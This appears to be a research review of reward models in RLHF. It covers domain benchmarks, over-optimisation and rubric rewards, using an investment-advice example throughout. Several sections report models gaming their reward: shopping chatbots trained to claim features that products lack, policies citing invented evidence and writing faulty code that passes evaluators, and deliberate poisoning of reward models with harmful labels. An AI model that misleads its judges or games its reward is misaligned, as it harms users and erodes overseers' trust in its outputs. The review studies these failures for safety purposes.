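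The result shows that training on ethical examples can change a model's financial choices as a side effect. The new choices weren't necessarily worse, because the gamble offers no average gain, so a cautious person should stake nothing. The researchers suggest that a safety bias in the reward function may have caused the change, but they describe ordinary fine-tuning on examples, without a reward model. The effect has not proved general, since most of the leading models in the 2026 benchmark were close to neutral after far more extensive training.

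### Tracing a failure to its source

None of these studies tested a reward model on its own. The user studies show what a reward model would learn if a developer trained it on such ratings. The tests of finished assistants found failures that could have started at any stage of training. One experiment could link the ratings to the failures.

A developer would first write plans for clients with a known constraint, such as the 68-year-old who needs $250,000 in 18 months. Some plans would meet the constraint and others would break it, and each would have a cheerful and a sober version. The most informative comparisons would be between a cheerful plan that breaks the constraint and a sober one that meets it. Clients in similar circumstances would choose the adviser they would rather use, and financial planners would judge the same pairs for suitability. About 200 independent votes would usually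 be enough to detect a 60–40 preference.

The developer would then fit one reward model to the clients' choices and another to the planners', and use each to train a copy of the same policy. A third copy would get no reward training. To test all three, the developer would change one fact about new clients, such as when they need the money (15 years instead of 18 months), and measure how much the recommended share in stocks changed.

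If clients chose the cheerful plans that broke the constraint, the flaw would be in the rankings. If planners chose correctly but the reward model fitted to their choices still scored those plans higher, the flaw would be in the reward model. If the reward model scored new plans correctly but the policy trained on it still produced plans that ignored the deadline, the problem would be in how the policy learned from the scores. The third copy would help explain Ross and Lo's result. If its advice already depended on stated risk tolerance and little else, reward training could not have created that pattern, though it might have failed to correct it.

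## How well do existing reward models judge specialised work?

To find out whether a failure started in the reward model, researchers have to test that model on its own. They use benchmarks of responses whose correct order is known, as in the tests of personalisation.

### How a reward-model benchmark works

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots, so a reward model is unlikely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

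The researchers identified good responses differently across domains. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate. For maths, they used majority voting and then checked every item by hand. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether the response obeyed. The other domains cover safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer to such a question above every wrong one, with comparatively small differences among the right answers. Investment advice is similar, since several portfolios may suit a client while others clearly don't.

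Reward models that score high on the benchmark tend to do well at best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 drafts on tasks that included maths, code and factual questions. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Benchmark scores were less useful for predicting the results of policy training. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some with higher scores did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of reusing the model itself.

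### What an average leaves out

Accuracy weights every error equally, so a high average can hide failures on a rare constraint, such as a contraindication, or poor performance across a whole domain.

The leading model on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 66.3% on precise instructions. The runner-up scored 54.4% on precise instructions, and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%. This was the weakest domain for all the leading models. It is also the closest the benchmark comes to testing hard constraints, because a response either obeys a precise instruction or doesn't.

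Benchmarks for computer code show the same problem. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tests reward models on about 8,900 pairs of code samples in eight programming languages. Many pairs consist of a piece of code and the better version that a programmer replaced it with. Each pair tests one of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, readability or security. One of the strongest existing reward models, Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, chose the better sample in 88.8% of the correctness pairs, 73.3% of the security pairs and 61.3% of the speed pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Its overall accuracy was as high as 78.4% mainly because more than half of the pairs test correctness.

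Paul and colleagues then trained their own scalar reward models, which output a single number, on more than 350,000 code pairs. For most of the pairs, the prompt stated the criterion. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.8% on correctness and 93.3% on security. These scores may overstate the model's accuracy, because much of the training and test data came from the same collection process, although from different software projects and dates. Still, the result shows that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry method can learn a specialised criterion if enough of the pairs are about it.

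### Legal work

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling a statute to drafting an indictment. About 30 language models wrote the responses. Annotators with legal knowledge turned a reference answer for each task into a rubric, and a program or a language model graded the responses. The researchers paired responses whose grades differed by at least 10%, and a person checked each pair against the rubric.

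If that person disagreed with the automatic grader, the researchers dropped the pair. This makes the labels cleaner but removes contested cases, and the 10% rule had already removed many close ones. Competent lawyers may disagree about whether a client should settle or go to trial, and the benchmark is a weak test of how reward models handle such questions.

Even the remaining labels are uncertain, since people agreed with one another only about 80% of the time in a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs. The check covered fewer than 70 pairs, so the true rate could be ten points higher or lower. Still, this much disagreement makes small differences between the best judges hard to interpret.

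| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General language model | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | General language model | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General language model | 75.7% |
| LegalOne-8B | Legal language model | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar reward model | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar reward model | 68.9% |
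| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General language model | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar reward model | 67.0% |

The model that led RewardBench 2 scored only 70.9% on the legal pairs, where guessing gets 50%. Its sister model, built on Qwen3-8B, scored lower on RewardBench 2 (78.4%) but higher on the legal pairs (78.1%). Qwen's stronger Chinese may explain the reversal. A developer who used RewardBench 2 to choose between the two for Chinese legal work would have picked the worse one.

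Adding the reference answer to the judge's prompt raised Claude's accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8%. The gain was largest for tasks with a fairly definite answer. Claude rose from 87.5% to 96.1% on decision tasks, such as predicting a court's sentence, but only from 82.7% to 85.5% on drafting legal documents. GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5 got worse at judging drafts. Part of the gain arose because the labels were based on rubrics derived from the same reference answers. An assistant advising a new client would have no reference answer, so this method is more useful for training and testing than for choosing among drafts for a client.

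Huang and colleagues also trained reward models on exam questions and other legal tasks. GPT-5.2 graded six responses to each task using a reference answer, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The researchers used 39,000 of these pairs to train two small models, each once as a scalar reward model and once as a generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
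|---|---|---|
| No legal training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| No legal training, with reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Scalar model after legal training | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Generative model after legal training | 79.0% | 70.8% |

Scalar training made the stronger base model less accurate and the weaker one more accurate. Giving Qwen3-8B a reference answer helped more than either kind of training. The training pairs may have been too easy, since they always paired the best of six responses with the worst, while the benchmark also includes pairs closer in quality.

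In a small practical test, ten judges each chose one of four drafts that a small model had written for each of 100 questions from two other legal benchmarks. Without a judge, the drafts scored 51.0 on average. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge raised the score to 54.3, while using the lowest-ranked judge, an older Skywork model, gave 50.9. The judges ranked in nearly the same order as on LegalRewardBench, though even the best added only about three points.

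### Medical work

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,026 medical images with questions, such as what diagnosis a scan suggests. For each question, three general practitioners chose between two responses on accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality. None of these categories separately covers whether an answer could harm the patient.

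Most of the open models scored between 51% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. One of the best was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 65.0%. Specialised medical models such as HuatuoGPT-Vision did little better than chance, and even the best proprietary models reached only moderate accuracy. Further training on the researchers' own data improved accuracy substantially. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current ones. The results fit the legal finding that specialised knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model good at judging answers in that field.

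The labels are also less certain than Ding and colleagues suggest. They note that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer they checked, but this is guaranteed when three doctors choose between two options.

Binary preference labels record which answer is better but not by how much, and *ProMedical* (2026) considers them inadequate for medicine. If a reward model picks the right answer in 80% of cases, the labels don't show whether its errors are mostly trivial or mostly dangerous.

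### Why general language models often judge better

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general language models are currently the best legal judges, and suggest that general preference data transfers poorly to law. Their table supports the ranking, but much of the advantage comes from using larger and more capable models. Among models of the same size and base, neither reward models nor general language models were consistently better. The newer Skywork reward models beat their base models, by 78.1% to 75.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 70.9% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. But the older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0%, and the scalar reward model that Huang and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B scored 73.0%, both lower than their base models.

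A general language model also has the advantage of reading both responses together, so it can detect when one cites a statute that the other omits, whereas a scalar model scores each response separately. Longer reasoning helped less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 86.2% with extended reasoning switched off, and Qwen3-8B did slightly better without it. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first didn't reliably help either, and lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy from 80.7% to 71.8%.

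On code, the scalar models did better than the generative ones. Paul and colleagues found that generative reward models were poor at grading one piece of code at a time, because a grade written as text often can't express small differences. LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b, the runner-up on RewardBench 2 with 82.1%, scored 27.9% on their benchmark, well below chance, probably because identical grades counted as errors. The comparison doesn't include recent Claude or GPT models, which might do better, especially if they could compare two samples side by side.

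Side-by-side comparison takes more computation, though. A scalar model needs 16 scores to choose among 16 drafts. A judge that compares every pair in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the first response, needs 240 comparisons. A knockout tournament would need far fewer, but a single error by the judge could eliminate a good draft in an early round.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A reward model can score well on a benchmark by relying on features that merely tend to accompany good answers. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for such features in RewardBench 2. In the domain that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned length and formatting. In the safety domain, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly. The search examined only the benchmark's data, so it doesn't show whether reward models use these features.

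Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested what reward models actually pick up from human preferences. They trained the same small model 25 times on different subsets of the data. Each preference pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was missing from the other five, which allowed them to calculate

memorisation = (average probability of the human's choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

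If the averages are 95% and 40%, memorisation is 0.55, and the models predict the choice correctly only because they have seen it. If both averages are 95%, memorisation is 0, because the models can predict the choice from other pairs.

The reward models tended to memorise pairs where the person strongly preferred one response. Ideally, a model would learn general rules for easy pairs like these and memorise only the difficult exceptions. In one of the two datasets, the memorisation may be partly because the training loss used the strength of the preference. But the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the models had no direct information about preference strength.

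The models also learned incidental patterns from how the researchers had collected the data. In the dataset with responses from 21 chatbots, the reward model's performance depended most on which chatbot had written each response. Such patterns may help a model on a benchmark with the same chatbots, but they do not help it judge whether a new answer suits a client.

When judging pairs they hadn't seen, the models relied too heavily on simple signs of quality, especially length and compliance with the request. They mostly had to memorise the cases where people preferred a brief answer or a refusal. This could put Response B at a disadvantage, because it asks the 68-year-old for more information before recommending anything. The study used general conversations and a model with only 1 billion parameters, although a smaller version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.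 It measured associations, so it doesn't prove that length or compliance caused any particular score.

### Does a high rank predict other qualities?

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared scores on the original RewardBench with results on tests of safety, ethics and social bias. Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at recognising safe and ethical responses, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But 11 of these were policies trained with DPO, which can be scored as if they were reward models. Among the 13 dedicated reward models, the correlation was only 0.48, which could be due to chance.

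Higher-ranked models were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52), but less likely to avoid gender stereotypes (−0.37). Rank had almost no relation to the size of a model's preference for male or female pronouns (−0.09).

An overall bias score can hide opposite biases on different topics. One Skywork model chose the stereotypical sentence in about 51% of all pairs, which looks neutral. But it did so in 64% of the pairs about gender and 40% of those about religion, and the two tendencies largely cancelled out. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt. One 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of ethical comparisons rose from 42% to 69% when the prompt described what kind of situation to look for. A developer who needs a particular quality, such as equal treatment of men and women, has to test for it directly, using several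 prompt wordings.

### When harmful labels spread to other fields

None of these benchmarks covers financial advice, but *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) includes 100 financial pairs in a test of 799 pairs from eight fields. Each pair has a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one. In a pair of this kind, a 27-year-old has $11,000 of credit-card debt at 22% interest and a new job that matches retirement contributions. The sound answer is to contribute enough to get the full match and put the rest towards the debt. The harmful answer is to give up the match, which is worth several thousand dollars a year.

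Two existing reward models from the *Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025)* family, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3-8B, both gave the sound answer the higher score in all 799 pairs. So these models can distinguish sound advice from bad when the prompt contains the relevant facts and the error is obvious to anyone who knows the subject.

Puri and Prakash then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, deliberately labelling the harmful answer as the preferred one. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the training pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the test pairs, so that the models couldn't succeed by recognising one writer's style. As a control, the researchers trained each model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one.

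| Training | Llama-based model prefers harmful answer | Qwen-based model prefers harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Politer medical answers | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| Harmful medical answers | 87.6% | 91.5% |
| Harmful financial answers | 97.6% | 95.7% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.5% for the Llama-based model after financial training, but the results for the individual fields average 97.6%. The preference for harmful answers spread well beyond the training field. After medical training alone, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer in 97% of the legal pairs and 83% of the financial ones.

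The two reward models differed more on open-ended questions, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. After financial training, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 37% of the time and the Qwen-based model 51%. Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models with DPO on the same pairs. The Llama model's preference for harmful answers rose from about 25% to 67–71%, but the Qwen model's rose only from about 23% to 30–31%. The researchers measured the language models' preferences by answer probability, not reward score, so the comparison with the reward models is indirect.

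RewardBench 2 would have given little warning, since the Llama-based model's overall score fell from 83.8% to about 79%, still above the unaltered Qwen-based model's 77.9%. The two models' safety scores fell by 7 to 12 points, but the safety domain tests how well a model judges when a request should be refused, not how well it detects bad medical or financial advice.

The scores also changed in a way that accuracy did not show. The original Llama-based model scored sound answers 37 points higher than harmful ones on average. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the gap had shrunk to 8 or 9 points, although the model still usually scored sound answers higher. The politeness training also reduced the gap, to 3 points. It seems that narrow training of either kind brings the scores closer together, and that training on harmful labels can then reverse their order with only a small further change.

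Puri and Prakash's experiment is an extreme case, because every label in the harmful training sets was wrong by design, whereas Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians chose the answer they rated as more harmful in only 4% of votes. Puri and Prakash also didn't train a policy on the altered reward models, so they don't show that the harmful preference would affect the answers users see.

The politeness control is closer to a flaw that could arise in ordinary medical labelling. On the medical test pairs, it led the Llama-based model to prefer the harmful answer 22% of the time, and 40% when the researchers updated all the model's weights instead of a small added set. The politer training answers were often less specific and more hedged. The harmful test answers were also more hedged, which may explain part of the effect. A developer who trains a reward model on specialised pairs could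 catch such a change by testing the model on sound and harmful answers from several fields before and after training.

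## What happens when a policy is optimised against a score that misses a requirement?

A reward model can rank most test pairs correctly and still produce a policy that often breaks a requirement. A benchmark averages the reward model's errors over typical responses, but optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, where the errors may be concentrated.

### How selection multiplies a rare violation

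Suppose a policy writes many investment plans for the 68-year-old, and 5% of them put the $250,000 she needs at risk. The reward model has learned too small a penalty for this, and the plans that ignore her deadline tend to sound more confident. The scores of compliant plans follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of violating plans follow one centred on 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Among plans with a score of s,

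odds of a violation = (0.05 / 0.95) × e^(s − 1/2)

The first factor is the odds of a violation before seeing the score, and the second is the ratio of the two curves' heights at s. At a score of 2 the odds are 0.24, so about 19% of plans with that score violate the requirement. The share rises to 39% at a score of 3 and 64% at a score of 4.

A test of pairwise accuracy would barely show the problem. Only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one violating plan, and the reward model gets 76% of those wrong. If it ranked every other pair correctly, its overall accuracy would still be about 93%.

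In best-of-n selection, a larger n means a higher winning score and more violations:

| Plans drawn (n) | Chance that the selected plan is a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 16 | 19% |
| 100 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

If violating plans instead scored −1 on average, with the same spread, selecting for high scores would reduce violations. Only 0.4% of plans scoring 2 would be violations, and 0.2% of those scoring 3. But a lower average isn't enough if the scores of violating plans vary more, which could easily happen if the reward model's training data included few of them. With an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2, violations make up 6% of plans scoring 2, 24% of those scoring 3 and 78% of those scoring 4, even though this reward model scores the compliant plan higher in 67% of the pairs that contain one of each. A developer therefore needs to check how often the top-scoring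 responses break the constraint, as well as how violations score on average.

### Reward minus distance

For policy training, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the responses the new policy writes, of ln(new probability / starting probability). If every response the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. The training program estimates the KL penalty token by token and adds the reward model's score at the end of the response.

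The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. The formula for the ideal policy, which is also the basis of DPO, multiplies the odds of a violation in the example by e^(1/β). The share of violations rises from 5% to 13% at β = 1, to 28% at β = 0.5 and to 74% at β = 0.25. A stronger penalty (a larger β) makes the increase smaller, but no strength brings the share below 5%.

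*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a policy trained this way can't write a response that the starting policy gave zero probability. The penalty could therefore enforce a constraint only if the starting policy never broke it. It can even make violations harder to remove. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that once training with a penalty is close to its optimum, making bad outputs rarer lowers the average return.

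### Over-optimisation curves

Suppose each violation lowers a plan's true value to the woman by 10 points, which the score leaves out. Allowing for the chance of a violation, plans scoring 1.5 are worth about 0.25 on average, while plans scoring 3 are worth −0.9. True quality first rises with the score and then falls, a pattern called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it. Paying people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the gain in gold score followed

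- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n selection
- d × (a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly it fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The distance for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

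Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mostly to features that accompany quality in the training data but no longer do under optimisation. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Random errors in the scores would not normally explain the fall. If the errors are unrelated to quality and follow a bell curve, choosing higher scores still improves quality, only more slowly.

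Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the effect.

### When the distance penalty helps

In the 2022 experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whether or not training included a penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

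The useful distance depends on the amount of preference data, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that in a simplified model the gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on distance, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality and p the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling. More comparisons raise it slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37%.

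In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator, the best achievable gain grew roughly as the formula predicts, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models. The theory also assumes that labels differ from true quality only by random noise, so it does not apply if annotators consistently overlook the woman's deadline.

The kind of error matters as well as the amount of data. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the distance penalty can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. Suppose the original model produces a certain response once in a trillion times, and the reward model scores it a million points too high. If the policy learns to produce it once in 100,000 times, the average score rises by 10 points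 while the KL distance is only about 0.00015. The penalty barely increases, and users get almost no benefit from the higher score.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit. The scores of the two reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed, but they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. The errors in the investment example are not independent of quality, because the score is too high exactly when a plan breaks the constraint.

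Some researchers have changed the penalty or dropped it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the starting policy in the penalty with the current one worked better than keeping the penalty fixed or gradually weakening it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training for reasoning uses no penalty. It argues for correcting the score itself, because a policy kept within a distance limit is still optimised against the wrong score, only over a smaller area.

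Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that it performs worse when n is too large. But Sriraman and Block (2026) show in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if the reward model makes few pairwise errors, a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate (the chance of beating a typical response from the starting policy). They also propose a variant whose win rate doesn't fall as n grows.

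But a low rate of pairwise errors doesn't guarantee a small loss of true quality, because a win rate counts every loss equally, whether the plan is slightly worse than its rival or leaves the woman $22,000 short.

### Rated before the outcome is known

In these experiments, a response counts as good if the gold reward model scores it highly. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't detect a second gap, between what annotators prefer and what people want.

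Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied that gap using shopping advice. A customer chooses among three products and has one absolute requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's prompt lists the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers defined the customer's true utility as

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
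- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

Paying $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 gives a utility of 0.77.

A language model with 70 billion parameters simulated the customers. For each of 10,000 training pairs, it read conversations with two stores' chatbots and chose the more satisfying service, without being told whether the products met the requirement. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train Llama 2 7B, a small language model.

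As training continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The final chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and an average utility of −0.71. At least 71% of the simulated customers must therefore have bought a product that failed their requirement, because only those purchases have negative utility. The chatbot trained with DPO had an average rating of 0.95 and a higher average utility, −0.51.

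A follow-up, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined what the chatbots told customers about the cheapest product:

| Cheapest product's required feature | Chatbot claims it is present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated in the chatbot's prompt | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The chatbots also answered multiple-choice questions about the same features. Their answers suggest that training reduced their tendency to report the facts much more than it reduced their knowledge of them. Better factual knowledge alone would therefore not fix the problem.

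### Convincing people of wrong answers

In an earlier experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for real people to detect. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

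Training raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 points in one version of the question-answering test and by 18.3 points in programming. The models cited invented or selective evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they later found by examining the code. In the question-answering test, the reward model never received the story, so it could only judge how plausible an argument sounded. The policy received such a short extract that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it.

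A repeat of one of the question-answering experiments used a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story for both policy and reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. Another version kept the other changes but again withheld the story from the reward model and gave the policy only a short extract, and accuracy stayed near chance.

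Wen and colleagues told the replicators that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges often can't check long documents. The replication did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, so it doesn't settle whether those results hold. But it greatly weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF, and suggests that a policy can learn to answer correctly when the reward model has the information needed to recognise a correct answer.

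In the shopping experiment, too, the judge read the chatbot's claims but never saw the product. An annotator comparing investment plans reads the recommendation but doesn't see the woman's bank balance 18 months later. A policy can earn a higher score by improving the result or by making the judge expect a better one. A confident promise is often easier to produce than a good result, and training rewards both if the judge can't tell them apart.

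### Feedback after the outcome

*RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) addresses this by showing judges a simulated outcome before they choose. The simulated customer buys a product, learns whether it met the requirement, and only then compares the two stores. The chatbot's claims don't affect whether the television has 8K resolution, so a false claim can no longer improve that part of the feedback.

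With this change, the average utility of the Llama 2 chatbot was 0.18 instead of −0.71, although its satisfaction rating was only 0.41. The result didn't depend on a powerful simulator, since utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes.

Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots, built on Llama 3 8B and trained with DPO, with 200 people. Each participant was assigned a requirement, questioned a chatbot by choosing from fixed options, and decided whether to buy.

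| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally. A developer who collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

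Feedback given in hindsight can correct only the problems that the judge sees. In one failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention a $770 model that also had adjustable racks. The customer learned that the $950 dishwasher had the racks but never learned about the cheaper one, so the feedback didn't penalise the omission.

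Investment outcomes are harder to use because they depend on luck. Suppose the stock-heavy plan leaves the 68-year-old unable to make her withdrawal in 15% of simulated futures and earns more than the cautious plan in the other 85%. If each judge sees one future, about 85% of them will prefer the stock-heavy plan, and a reward model fitted to their choices will score it 1.7 points higher. To avoid this, the developer would have to show every judge the full range of futures. This is also closer to the legal test, which is whether the broker had a reasonable basis for the recommendation rather than whether the investment did well.

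## Do rubrics capture what rankings miss?

Besides showing judges the outcome, a developer can give them a rubric, a written list of criteria to mark one by one. An annotator comparing two plans for the 68-year-old may overlook that she needs the money in 18 months, but a judge that has to answer "Does the plan keep her $250,000 safe until she needs it?" is much less likely to.

### From a checklist to a reward

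A rubric reward needs criteria, weights, a judge (usually a language model) and a rule for combining the judge's answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested two combining rules. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote a short rubric of yes-or-no criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, judged the responses.

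One rule is a weighted sum:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Under the other rule, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single grade from 1 to 10, so the judge decides how much each criterion counts.

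The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then made the responses that scored above their group's average more likely.

One of the rubrics concerns a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is harmful. The rubric gives points for both the calculation and the smaller dose. Under the weighted sum, a response that calculated 780 correctly but recommended giving it all at once could still earn about a third of the points.

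### What the HealthBench gains compare

Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained on one overall grade based on a rubric scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model trained on a judge's overall rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rubric training gave a relative gain of up to 7%.

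In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The judge gave one overall grade in every row of this table:

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt and response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
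| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat unguided ratings. They have a smaller advantage over giving the judge a reference answer, and that advantage disappears if the rubric's author had no reference answer. The paper describes even this weakest type of rubric as significantly better than giving the judge a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points.

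Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8% in a separate comparison, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at anticipating the most serious mistakes, which a hard constraint needs to cover.

None of these baselines is a reward model trained on human rankings, so the experiment doesn't compare rubrics with ordinary RLHF. The main HealthBench comparison also used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing, which may favour policies that had learned to score well with that judge.

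### A polished plan that breaks the rule

Suppose the 68-year-old has told the assistant how much cash she needs and when. A developer writes the rubric below, using the same weights as Gunjal and colleagues. One plan is polished but puts 80% in stocks, and the other is plain but keeps her cash safe.

| Criterion | Weight | Polished plan | Plain plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps $250,000 safe until the withdrawal | 1.0 | No | Yes |
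| Explains why she can't afford a loss | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Says how to divide her savings | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains fees | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains taxes | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Has a clear layout | 0.3 | Yes | No |
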